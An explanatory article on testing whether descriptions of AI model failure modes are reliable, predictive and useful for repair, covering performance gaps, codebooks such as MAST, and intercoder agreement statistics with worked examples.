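# Testing whether descriptions of AI model failures are reliable, predictive and useful for repair

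## What it takes for a failure to be describable in words

Error analysis is the study of the cases a machine-learning system gets wrong. It usually produces a few statements about where or how the system fails, such as "the image model misses stop signs in snow" or "one software agent ignores what another has just reported." People then act on these statements by collecting more data, rewriting instructions, or sometimes holding a product back.

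The work usually involves collecting errors, sorting them into groups, describing each group and then acting on the descriptions. Software now does much of this. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters a language model's wrong answers and has another language model describe each cluster. The describing model is also given nearby questions that the tested model got right, which helps it identify the limits of the failure. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents, meaning language models that take actions over many steps. It collected 1,244 failures from 22 agent configurations and produced 536 descriptions.

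A description can cover a group of errors only if they have something in common. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) separates systematic errors, which share a cause, from random ones, which don't. If a term is missing from a system's dictionary, the system misses it every time, and adding one entry fixes all of those errors. A novel misspelling shares no cause with other errors. The sensible response to random errors is to document them and decide whether their rate is tolerable.

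A shared outcome isn't enough either. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to produce a report. It may have computed the total and stopped without saving anything, or it may have tried to save the file and the write failed. "Missing report" fits both cases, but they need different corrections. Huang and colleagues want a narrower description, such as "the agent stops after computing, without delivering the file". To test whether an error like that recurs, they build new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the surroundings, for instance by replacing a spreadsheet with a database query. They count the error as a behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

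### Stop signs in snow

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) starts with the example of a company testing an object-detection model for a self-driving car. An algorithm finds groups of dash-cam photos on which the model makes many errors. A practitioner looks through one group and concludes that the model misses stop signs in snowy environments. The company can then send cars to film in snowy regions or delay the launch there.

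If the conclusion is wrong and the model does just as well in snow as anywhere else, a winter of filming is wasted, and retraining on the new photos may even make the model worse on other groups, as Johnson and colleagues point out. The false sense of safety is probably worse. If the model actually fails when the sun is low behind the sign, the company will retrain on snow, consider the problem fixed, and send cars out in bright weather with the same fault.

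A *failure mode* is a recurring way that a system goes wrong. A *description* is the wording meant to pick out a failure mode, from a short phrase to a full definition with examples. A *slice* is a subset of the data on which the model does worse than average, and algorithms often find slices before anyone has named them. In the example, the slice is a set of photos, and the description "stop signs in snow" is a claim about what those photos have in common.

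Other terms come from content analysis, the social-science practice of sorting texts or images into defined categories and checking that independent people sort them the same way. A *code* is a named category with a definition. A *codebook*, which papers on AI failures often call a taxonomy, is the full set of codes with the rules for applying them. A *coder* is the person or language model that applies the codes.

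MAST, the standard codebook for failures in groups of cooperating agents, illustrates why coders need rules for applying failure codes. According to *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), it condenses hundreds of annotated traces into fourteen failure modes. A *trace* is the full record of what an agent or group of agents said and did on a task. One of the fourteen codes is "Ignored Other Agent's Input", which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) glosses as "Agent disregards feedback." A coder can't tell from the name or the gloss whether the code covers an agent that thanks its colleague for the feedback, restates it correctly and changes nothing, so the codebook needs a rule for such cases.

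### The performance gap

For a description of the stop-sign kind, there is a simple measure of whether it is true. Let $D$ be all the photos of stop signs, let $\Phi$ be the ones that match the description, and let $f$ be the model. Johnson and colleagues define the *performance gap* as the model's average accuracy minus its accuracy on the matching cases:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

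Here $x$ is a photo, $y$ is the right answer, and $\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$ is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The description counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which Johnson and colleagues mostly set to 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

Suppose the company has 1,000 photos of stop signs and the model finds the sign in 900 of them, an accuracy of 0.90. Snow appears in 50 of the photos, and the model finds the sign in 30 of those, an accuracy of 0.60. The gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so the description passes.

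But the practitioner never saw these counts. The algorithm displayed a slice of, say, 20 missed signs, 16 of them in snow. The same slice could have come from a collection with 200 snowy photos, in which the model found 180 of the signs. Accuracy in snow would then be 0.90 and the gap would be zero. Both collections contain 20 snowy misses, but the second has that many because snow is common in it. Since the algorithm selected only misses, nobody can tell the two collections apart from the slice, however well the description fits its photos. The test needs photos chosen because they match the description, including all those the model got right.

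Collecting those photos takes the most work, because someone has to decide what counts as snow in each one. Some descriptions make this kind of decision nearly impossible. Johnson and colleagues, for example, mention stop signs that are "far away from the camera". Until someone specifies how far, $\Phi$ has no definite membership and the formula has no definite value.

### Agreement, prediction and repair

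There are three things to test about a description.

- **Agreement**: do independent coders who have only the description pick out the same cases? Researchers usually report this with coefficients that correct for chance.
- **Prediction**: does the model fail more often on *held-out cases* that match the description, meaning cases that nobody used to write or revise it?
- **Repair**: is the description enough to guide a change that removes the failure?

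A change that repairs one failure can also repair or cause others. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) measures whether a revision repairs the failure that prompted it, whether it also repairs other failures of the same kind, and how the overall score changes after subtracting whatever the revision broke. The subtraction matters a lot. In one system whose coding agents rewrite their own code, the paper found that a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 programming tasks and broke about 6.

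*Coverage* is a separate measure, the share of observed failures that fit some code in the codebook. In the invented collection with 50 snowy photos, the model missed 100 signs, 20 of them in snow. A codebook with snow as its only code would therefore have a coverage of 20%, leaving the other 80 misses unexplained even if the description were perfect.

Vague descriptions can easily achieve high coverage. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, give the example of "complex problem solving", which might cover many of a model's errors but also a great many of its correct answers. They therefore pair coverage with an error ratio, the number of wrong answers in a group divided by the number of right ones (20/30, or about 0.67, for the snowy photos). When they sorted school mathematics problems by skill and kept the groups with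 a ratio of at least 0.5, only one group remained for GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors. Five groups remained for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors.

### Passing one test and failing another

Invented cases show why a description that does well on one of these tests still has to be checked with the others.

Coders can agree on where a description applies even when it has nothing to do with the model's failures. For example, two coders given the description "stop sign next to a parked car" might give the same answer on 98 out of 100 photos, while the model finds 90% of these signs, the same rate as everywhere else. Agreement is even weaker evidence for a description when the coders share habits, as two language models may. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* points out that agreement between language models can't establish that a codebook is faithful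 to human judgement.

It is stranger, but possible, for a description to predict failures when coders disagree about what it covers. Suppose two coders each pick 40 photos that fit the description "visually confusing scene". One picks photos with cluttered backgrounds, the other picks photos with glare, and only five photos are on both lists. The model does 25 points worse than average on each list. Each coder has found a real weak spot, but a third person given only the description can't count on finding either, because the phrase could mean clutter, glare or something else.

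A description can also predict failures accurately and still be a poor guide to repair. Suppose the gap in snow really is 30 points, but only because the cars in the snowy region carry an older camera with a blurry lens. The company films 5,000 snowy scenes with a new camera and retrains the model, which still misses signs in images from the old cameras. The description "stop signs in snow" correctly identified where the model fails, but not that the blurry lens was the cause.

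Something like this may have happened on real roads. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US auto safety regulator is reviewing whether a Waymo software update adequately fixed a defect with a specific and seemingly clear description: after initially slowing or stopping, a car could drive past a school bus whose red lights were flashing or whose stop arm was out. The regulator said that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating all the affected vehicles. The regulator has opened a query but has not yet reached a finding.

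A wrong description can also lead to a successful repair, and the error is easy to miss because the model improves. Suppose snow makes no difference to the model, but the company thinks it does and retrains on 5,000 winter photos. Many of these happen to contain small, distant signs. The model gets better at distant signs all year round, its overall score goes up, and the company wrongly concludes that snow was the problem.

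In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which a language model reads feedback on its answers and rewrites its own instructions. In some runs, they deliberately put wrong answers into the feedback as if they were the correct ones. Final accuracy on three sets of hard questions was not significantly lower than with truthful feedback. Their best explanation is that the rewriting mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely uses anything from a particular question. With 30 runs per setting, their main comparisons each had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a large drop, so they could have missed a small one. Even so, a successful repair is poor evidence for the diagnosis behind it unless someone has also tried the repair with a wrong diagnosis.

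### Why a plausible description is weak evidence

Many descriptions never go through any of these tests. Someone reads the description, sees that it matches the examples and moves on. This is a problem because people and language models can produce a matching description for almost any set of examples.

On the human side this is an old complaint. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that human understanding tends to suppose "more order and regularity in the world than it finds". van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, studied people who see patterns in randomly generated coin tosses, and found that the tendency goes along with belief in conspiracy theories and the supernatural. One needn't believe in either to do it with photos, though: the computer science students in Johnson and colleagues' user study wrote descriptions even for errors drawn at random, and only 35%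 of those that the researchers could check were correct. (Some of those hits were probably earned, since a random draw of errors will contain extra cases from any real weak spot.)

Language models also see patterns in random data. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain the regularity in short series of numbers, 100 of which were random. On average, the models called a random series random only 12.8% of the time. Otherwise they nearly always offered a rule, which was usually wrong. When the prompt was changed to allow "random" as an answer, the average rose to 75.8%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking reached only 30%. Much of the problem therefore comes from how the question is worded. Asking a model what a group of failures has in common carries the same risk, because the question implies that they have something in common.

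Asking a model to check its own work helps less than one might hope, because a model can propose a rule that it would reject as a judge. When Ishikawa and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 grade its own answers for the random series, only 52 out of 100 passed. These models were from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well be more careful. Huang and colleagues' system still relies on this kind of check. The language model that writes each description also judges whether it covers its own group of failures and excludes similar ones outside the group. Huang and colleagues also test the descriptions on failures that they had withheld.

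A good test score can mislead if nobody knows what score to expect from noise. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined a popular method for explaining a language model's internal activity. A tool splits that activity into thousands of components, and a second language model describes what activates each one. The standard score measures how well the description helps a model recognise text that activates the component. The researchers ran this procedure on networks with randomly set weights, which had learned nothing, and in many settings the scores were similar to those for trained networks. The scores did reflect something, because they fell to about chance when the researchers fed the network pure noise instead of words. They probably reflected simple patterns in the text, which a component can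 pick up by, for example, responding to one particular word.

The same kind of control would work for descriptions of failures and would take little effort. Researchers would shuffle the labels so that "failure" falls on cases at random, then run the same grouping and describing procedure and count how many convincing descriptions it produces.

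## How content analysis tests a codebook

Content analysts have tested codebooks since the 1950s, mostly on newspaper articles, broadcasts and speeches. Their procedure can be applied to AI failures with little change. Researchers write a codebook and revise it until other people can use it, then measure how well those people agree when they code new cases.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) provide a useful worked example in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* They used 32 codes to classify the responses that news articles reported after AI incidents, such as lawsuits, apologies and withdrawn features. GPT-5-mini labelled 6,893 records, and two people then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The codes name responses to failures, but the arithmetic is the same as for codes that name the failures themselves, and the study includes the raw counts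 for every code.

### Writing and revising the codebook

Researchers first choose the unit, the thing that receives a code. Popchanovska and colleagues chose the record, which lists everything one article reported as a response. If they had coded each action separately, the same labels would have recurred many times for articles with long lists.

The choice of unit also matters for agent failures. Coders using a codebook such as MAST usually code the whole trace, but they could also code each step. An agent that ignores feedback at step 12 may well keep ignoring it until step 20, and two coders who agree about step 12 will then agree about the other eight steps almost automatically. Counting these as nine separate agreements would exaggerate the reliability. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, therefore require units that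 are independent of each other.

Next, each code needs an entry. In *Team Based Qualitative Analysis*, MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues give the entry six parts: the code's name, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote a similar entry for "Denial & Defensive-Based Actions". The code applies when a responsible party publicly rejects responsibility, denies the harm or declines to act, or when it stalls or stays silent about a known harm. This includes a company that says it obeyed the law and refuses to remove a system, but not one that disputes some technical claims while fixing the system. The code also excludes a defendant arguing its case in court, because lawsuits have their own code.

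The two coders never saw any of this. They worked from the same prompt as the model, which listed the names of the codes and some general rules, such as a maximum of five codes per record. Both coders applied the denial code to 20 records, and they disagreed about it on another 22. The exclusions might have settled some of those disagreements. The study's figures therefore show how consistently the coders applied the codes from little more than their names, and coders with the full codebook might agree more often.

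Coders then train on a pilot batch. They label it separately, compare their labels and work out what caused each disagreement. A coder may have lost concentration, a rule may be ambiguous, or the case may support two readings. Ambiguous rules need rewriting, usually with one example that the rule covers and one that it excludes. Menzner and Leidner (2026) say in *Multi-Label Agreement* that a codebook typically takes several such rounds.

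A codebook's reliability is judged by how well coders agree in a final round, on cases that nobody has used for training or revision. The pilot cases are unsuitable because coders remember how they settled them, and some of the rules exist only because of them. Hayes and Krippendorff add that the new cases should be a random sample of the material, and that coders should work separately, follow the same instructions, and be the kind of people one could find elsewhere. If only the people who wrote the codebook can apply it, their agreement may depend on knowledge they never wrote down.

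Researchers also have to measure agreement before the coders discuss the new cases, because coders who have resolved every difference agree 100% of the time, however bad the codebook is. Coders often settle their differences after this measurement to produce one final set of labels. The two annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, did this, and the paper correctly reports their agreement from before they settled their differences.

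### Reliability and validity

Reliability can mean three things. *Stability* means that a coder who codes the same cases again later gives them the same codes. *Reproducibility* means that different coders, working independently with the same instructions, give the same cases the same codes. *Accuracy* means that the codes match a trusted standard, such as labels from a panel of experts.

Intercoder reliability is reproducibility, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider arguably the strongest of these kinds of reliability and the most feasible to test. A coder may be stable only because of a private habit, and accuracy can't be tested for most AI failures because nobody has a trusted standard to compare with.

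Reliable codes can still lack *validity*, meaning that they don't capture what the researchers think they capture. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that coders can agree closely because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. Suppose a codebook defined "ignored feedback" as any reply that doesn't contain the word "feedback". Coders would agree almost perfectly, but they would all fail to flag an agent that thanks its colleague for the feedback and changes nothing. Reliability still matters, because unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely, as Krippendorff points out in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*.

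### The coefficients

For two coders and a single code, the calculation starts from four counts. Let $a$ be the number of cases that both coders marked with the code, $b$ the number that only the first marked, $c$ the number that only the second marked, and $d$ the number that neither marked, with $N$ cases in total. *Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which the coders gave the same answer:

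$$A_o=\frac{a+d}{N}$$

Raw agreement can be high by luck. Two coders who each mark 2% of the cases at random, without reading any of them, will agree on about 96%. Most coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$, and divide by the largest possible improvement on chance:

$$\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the coders agree no more often than they would by chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Let $p_1=(a+b)/N$ and $p_2=(a+c)/N$ be the shares of cases that each coder marked, and let $p$ be their average.

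| Coefficient | Chance agreement $A_e$ for a yes/no code | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi (π) | $p^2+(1-p)^2$ | Both coders mark cases at the same underlying rate |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ | Each coder has a rate of their own |
| PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) | $0.5$ | Yes and no are equally common |
| Gwet's AC1 | $2p(1-p)$ | Chance agreement shrinks as one answer becomes dominant |

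PABAK simplifies to $2A_o-1$, so it depends only on raw agreement, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out.

Pi and kappa both suit two coders who have each judged every case, and they usually give similar values. They differ more when one coder marks many more cases than the other. Suppose two coders disagree on 40 of 100 traces. If each coder marks 50 traces, both coefficients are 0.20. If one coder marks 70 and the other 30, so that all 40 disagreements go the same way, pi is still 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31. It's odd for a reliability coefficient to rise because disagreement is systematic, and Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason.

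For three or more coders there is *Fleiss' kappa*, which despite its name generalises Scott's pi. Let $n$ be the number of coders, $k$ the number of categories, and $n_{ij}$ the number of coders who put case $i$ in category $j$. The share of coder pairs that agree on case $i$ is

$$P_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}\Big/\binom{n}{2}$$

where $\binom{m}{2}=m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $m$ coders. $A_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all cases. Chance agreement is $A_e=\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of all labels that fall in category $j$. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of coders on every case. AC1 extends to more coders and categories in a similar way, with $A_e=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, the version given in *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025).

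*Krippendorff's alpha* (α) also works when some coders have skipped some cases. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For two coders and a yes/no code with nothing missing, this becomes

$$\alpha=1-(2N-1)\,\frac{b+c}{n_1n_0}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of yes and no answers from both coders together. In an example by Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two people judge ten items and disagree on four. They give 6 yes answers and 14 no answers, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4/(6 × 14) = 0.095, even though raw agreement is 60%. In another of his examples, four people judge twelve items with 7 of the 48 judgements missing. One item has only a single judgement, so it drops out of the calculation, and alpha for the rest is 0.743. (James describes alpha for two coders as equivalent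 to Cohen's kappa. It actually approaches Scott's pi as the number of cases grows.)

On an ordered scale, such as a severity rating from 1 to 4, alpha can also count small disagreements less than large ones. Weighted kappa does the same for two coders.

Many failures fit several codes. The simplest approach is to treat each code as a separate yes/no decision and calculate a coefficient for each, as Popchanovska and colleagues did. Researchers can also compare whole sets of codes with the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of labels that both coders gave by the number that either gave. The two coders in the incident study agreed on 931 of 1,417 labels, an index of 0.66, and gave identical sets to only 81 of the 300 records.

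Menzner and Leidner instead compare the coders' full lists of yes and no answers, so leaving out the same code counts as agreement. Adding irrelevant codes to the codebook therefore raises raw agreement without making coders any better at telling the relevant codes apart. They illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Coders may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it isn't a horse.

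### Two codes with 97% agreement

Two codes in the incident study, one for interventions by courts and law enforcement and one for protections against conflicts of interest, have almost the same raw agreement. The study reports the counts, raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, and the remaining coefficients can be calculated from the counts.

| | Court interventions | Conflict-of-interest protections |
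|---|---|---|
| Both coders yes | 50 | 1 |
| First coder only | 5 | 2 |
| Second coder only | 3 | 7 |
| Neither | 242 | 290 |
| Raw agreement | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Scott's pi | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| PABAK | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The first coder marked court interventions in 55 of the 300 records (18.3%), and the second in 53 (17.7%). Kappa compares the coders' agreement with the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.183 × 0.177 + 0.817 × 0.823 = 0.705, or about 211 records. The coders agreed on 292 records, 81 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 89 more.

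The two coders marked conflict-of-interest protections in only 3 and 8 records. Because both said "no" so often, they would agree on about 289 records by chance. They agreed on 291, which is fewer than 2 records above chance out of a possible 11.

When a code is very rare or very common, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) lists this *prevalence problem* as one of two paradoxes of kappa. The other is that kappa changes unpredictably with how often each coder uses each category.

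Some researchers blame kappa and use AC1 instead. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had given every case the same answer. The paper attributes this to the prevalence paradox and takes the high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But an annotator who judges every output correct hasn't shown that they can recognise an incorrect one, so a kappa of zero seems fair. If both annotators give the same single answer to every case, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. AC1 still has a value in that case, as *ragR* (2026) notes, although the data contain no evidence that either annotator can tell the cases apart.

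The conflict-of-interest code shows the same pattern. At least one coder marked it on ten records, and the coders agreed on only one of them. Despite this poor agreement about when the code applies, AC1 is slightly higher here than for court interventions. For the two coders who each mark 2% of cases at random, kappa averages zero, while PABAK is about 0.92 and AC1 about 0.96. Menzner and Leidner note that, in general, PABAK and AC1 can both be positive when coders answer independently at the same skewed rate. They recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards.

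Coders arguably deserve credit for agreeing that a code doesn't apply. Menzner and Leidner mention aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects, where nearly every box should stay empty and confirming that is part of the job. Reporting two figures is a simple way to address both concerns. *Positive agreement*, $2a/(2a+b+c)$, measures agreement on where the code applies, and *negative agreement*, $2d/(2d+b+c)$, measures agreement on where it doesn't. Negative agreement is 0.98 for both codes, but positive agreement is 0.93 for court interventions and 0.18 for conflict-of-interest protections.

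When a code is rare, a few disagreements are enough to make its kappa low. But rarity alone doesn't lower kappa. Both coders applied "Environmental Impact Management" to the same ten records and no others, so kappa for that code is 1.00.

### Why rare failure modes are hard to validate

With so few marked records, a single judgement can change kappa substantially. If the second coder hadn't marked the one shared conflict-of-interest record, kappa would have been −0.01. If the first coder had also marked one of the second coder's seven extra records, it would have been 0.32. The same changes to the court code would move kappa by about 0.01.

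More cases would help, but finding them takes a lot of reading. A random sample of 300 traces will contain about three examples of a failure mode that occurs in 1% of traces. To collect 50 examples, two people would have to read about 5,000 traces each. GPT-5-mini applied the even rarer conflict-of-interest code to only six of the 6,893 records, and Popchanovska and colleagues deliberately included all six in the sample. A random sample would most likely have contained none.

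Selecting cases this way is a sensible way to get enough examples, but it changes kappa. Suppose each coder recognises 90% of the real examples of a failure mode and wrongly marks 2% of the other cases, with independent errors. If half the cases in the sample are real examples, kappa is 0.78. If only 1% are, the same coders with the same codebook get 0.27. A kappa from a sample enriched with real examples therefore doesn't apply to ordinary cases.

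The lower figure also reflects a problem in the labels themselves. When real examples make up 1% of the cases, more than two thirds of the cases that each coder marks are false alarms, so counting failures from those labels would give a badly inflated total. The same arithmetic can contribute to the near-zero kappas of language models that code rare violations.

For a rare code, reading the disagreements is probably more useful than refining the coefficient. The two coders disagreed only nine times about conflict-of-interest protections. GPT-5-mini's labels for this code agree well with the second coder's (κ = 0.85) but poorly with the first coder's (κ = 0.21), so the two people may have understood the code's name differently. A written definition might fix that, but testing it would require new cases.

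### Thresholds and what to report

Researchers usually compare their coefficient with a published threshold. Krippendorff's rule is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and to discard anything lower. Landis and Koch (1977) proposed the best-known bands for kappa: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

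The same kappa can be rated differently depending on the rule used. Popchanovska and colleagues report a *pooled* kappa of 0.76 for their two coders, calculated from the average observed and chance agreement over all 32 codes. They call this "substantial", following Landis and Koch. On Fleiss's scale, anything over 0.75 is excellent. Under Krippendorff's rule, 0.76 would support only tentative conclusions.

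All of these thresholds are conventions. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their bands, which reflect personal opinion. James describes a proposal to drop universal cut-offs for complex or subjective tasks and to judge agreement against replications of the same study. The acceptable minimum should also depend on the consequences of a mistake. A company deciding whether to hold back a self-driving car needs more reliable labels than a researcher looking for ideas to follow up. No single cut-off suits both common and rare codes, since the careful coders in the invented example would fall just short of Krippendorff's 0.80 in one sample and far short in the other.

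A coefficient also needs a *confidence interval*, a range that allows for chance in which cases were sampled. Hayes and Krippendorff get one by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the coders' judgements, with repeats allowed, and calculating alpha for each. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, and alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff put the probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 at about 95%, and that it was below 0.70 at about 1%. The data would therefore be good enough for a project that requires an alpha of at least 0.70, but almost certainly not for one that requires 0.80.

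This method shows that kappa is much less certain for the rarer of the two incident codes. The interval runs from roughly 0.85 to 0.97 for court interventions, and from about zero to about 0.5 for conflict-of-interest protections, the rarer code. More than a third of the random samples will leave out the only record that both coders marked for conflict-of-interest protections, and kappa is then close to zero. Both intervals come from the same 300 records, so the total number of cases is a poor guide to how precise kappa is for any one code.

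The pooled kappa hides most of the differences in reliability between codes. It weights each code by $1-A_e$, where $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so court interventions count about eight times as much as conflict-of-interest protections. Rare codes get little weight, so adding more of them with poor agreement would hardly lower it. Under Krippendorff's cut-offs, 11 of the 32 codes are reliable enough to use, 13 support only tentative conclusions, and 8 fail. The denial code is one of the 8, with a kappa of 0.60, so anyone counting how often companies respond to incidents with denial can't rely on the pooled 0.76.

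## Human coders applying failure codebooks

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a codebook for failures in groups of cooperating agents, has a reported kappa of 0.88, above Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.80. Its fourteen codes fall into three categories: faults in the specification of the system or its task, misalignment between agents (such as "Ignored Other Agent's Input"), and failures to check the result.

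Six experts built the first version of the MAST codebook by reading about 150 traces and grouping the failures they found into codes. Three coders then labelled five traces separately, compared their labels and revised the codes. After three such rounds, covering 15 traces, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. That statistic compares two coders at a time, so the figure for three coders must be an average over pairs. MAST's developers later used a language model to apply the codes to many more traces.

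The developers had good reason to revise the codebook, because codes from open-ended reading start as the readers' own shorthand, and they wanted codes that would lead different people to the same conclusion about the same trace. But the 0.88 comes from the rounds in which the coders were still revising the codebook, so it is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

### What fifteen traces can show

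With fourteen codes and 15 traces, each pair of coders made 210 yes/no decisions. If each coder answered "yes" to one in five, they would agree on 68% of the decisions by chance. A kappa of 0.88 would then mean they disagreed on about 8 of the 210.

The decisions about a single trace aren't independent, though. Two coders who understand a confusing exchange differently may disagree about several codes at once, while on an easy trace coders agree on all fourteen. Resampling whole traces would give a fair confidence interval, but with only 15 traces the interval would probably be wide.

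The sample is even smaller for individual codes. A failure mode that occurs in 10% of traces has about a one-in-five chance of not appearing in any of the 15, and it is more likely to be absent than present in a single round of five. When it does appear, the coders have only one or two real examples to disagree about. The overall agreement score of 0.88 therefore doesn't show whether a particular code, such as agents ignoring each other, is reliable enough to count.

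### Revising until the coders agree

Chance alone can inflate the reported kappa, even when coders work honestly. Suppose a codebook has a true kappa of 0.70, and none of the revisions improve it. With so few traces, the measured kappa varies from round to round, say with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the coders stop as soon as they measure 0.80 or more, they have a 16% chance of stopping in any one round, 40% within three rounds and 58% within five. The kappa they report will average about 0.85, which is 0.15 too high.

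Teams can follow such a rule without explicitly adopting it, if those with a kappa of 0.60 tend to hold another round and those with 0.88 tend to write up their results.

Discussion also raises agreement through decisions that the written codebook doesn't record. For example, three coders might decide that an agent ignores feedback if it thanks the colleague who gave it but changes nothing. They will then agree about the next similar case, but a new coder will have to guess unless somebody writes the decision down.

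Merging codes can raise kappa too, at the cost of detail. Suppose two coders find a communication failure in the same 40 of 100 traces. Each puts half of the 40 under "ignored feedback" and half under "withheld information", but they choose the same code for only 20 traces, 10 of each kind. Kappa for either code is 0.38. If the coders merge the two into "poor communication", kappa becomes 1.00. Nothing about their judgement has improved, and a developer who reads "poor communication" no longer knows whether to change how the agent reads messages or what it sends. (Sometimes merging is right, because the distinction was never real. Kappa can't tell the coders which situation they are in.)

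Coders' memory is a further problem if they label the same cases again. This affects MAST's figure less, because its developers used different traces in each round. It probably matters more for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that carry out a whole research project, from first idea to written report. Its codebook has 45 codes. Three experts labelled 50 traces separately, revised the codes and repeated the exercise until they reached a consensus. Kappa was 0.85 in the fifth and last round.

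Fei and colleagues describe a single sample of 50 traces for all five rounds. If the experts reused it, they had discussed its difficult cases up to four times before the round that produced the 0.85. That figure would then show that three people can apply their own decisions consistently, but not how well the 45 definitions work on other traces.

### Traces from unseen systems

In a later round, human coders applied MAST to traces from systems that its developers hadn't used to build it, and kappa was 0.79. This is more informative than the 0.88 because nobody had adjusted the codes to fit those systems. It is also closer to what most users of MAST need to know, since a company classifying its own agents' failures will have traces that the developers never saw.

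The two figures are on either side of Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold, but the difference may be partly chance. With 210 decisions and the same rate of "yes" answers as before, 0.79 would mean about 14 disagreements instead of 8. The new systems' traces may also have been harder to judge, regardless of the codebook's quality.

Even an agreement of 0.79 may overstate what new users of MAST would reach, because coders who share unwritten decisions with the developers can apply those decisions to a new system.

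### The same codes with other clinicians

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested one codebook on two groups of coders. They studied systems in which several AI agents take on the roles of medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. GPT-5.2 read 720 traces and proposed labels for what had gone wrong, which two clinicians consolidated into ten codes.

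Two clinicians trained on the code definitions then worked separately, reading complete traces from outside the original 720 and marking every code that applied. On the 330 traces they both read, their kappa averaged 0.76 across the ten codes.

Zhu and colleagues recruited six clinicians for a separate check on a language model that applied the codes. Three of them judged each of 400 single steps, 40 for each code, and answered only whether one named failure had occurred at that step. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.63.

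| Code | Whole traces, two clinicians (Cohen's κ) | Single steps, three clinicians (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads facts in the input | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Neglects the image or other input | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Role doesn't suit the clinical task | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Fails to use specialist knowledge | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Repeats initial views | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Leaves conflicts unresolved | 0.72 | 0.62 |
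| Suppresses a correct minority view | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Authority bias | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Neglects contradictions in the reasoning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Contradicts itself across rounds | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Kappa was lower on single steps than on long discussions for eight of the ten codes, even though answering one question about one step is easier than checking a long discussion for ten failures. The sample should also have raised kappa, because the language model had flagged half of the steps as failures, and kappa is usually higher when a sample has many real examples.

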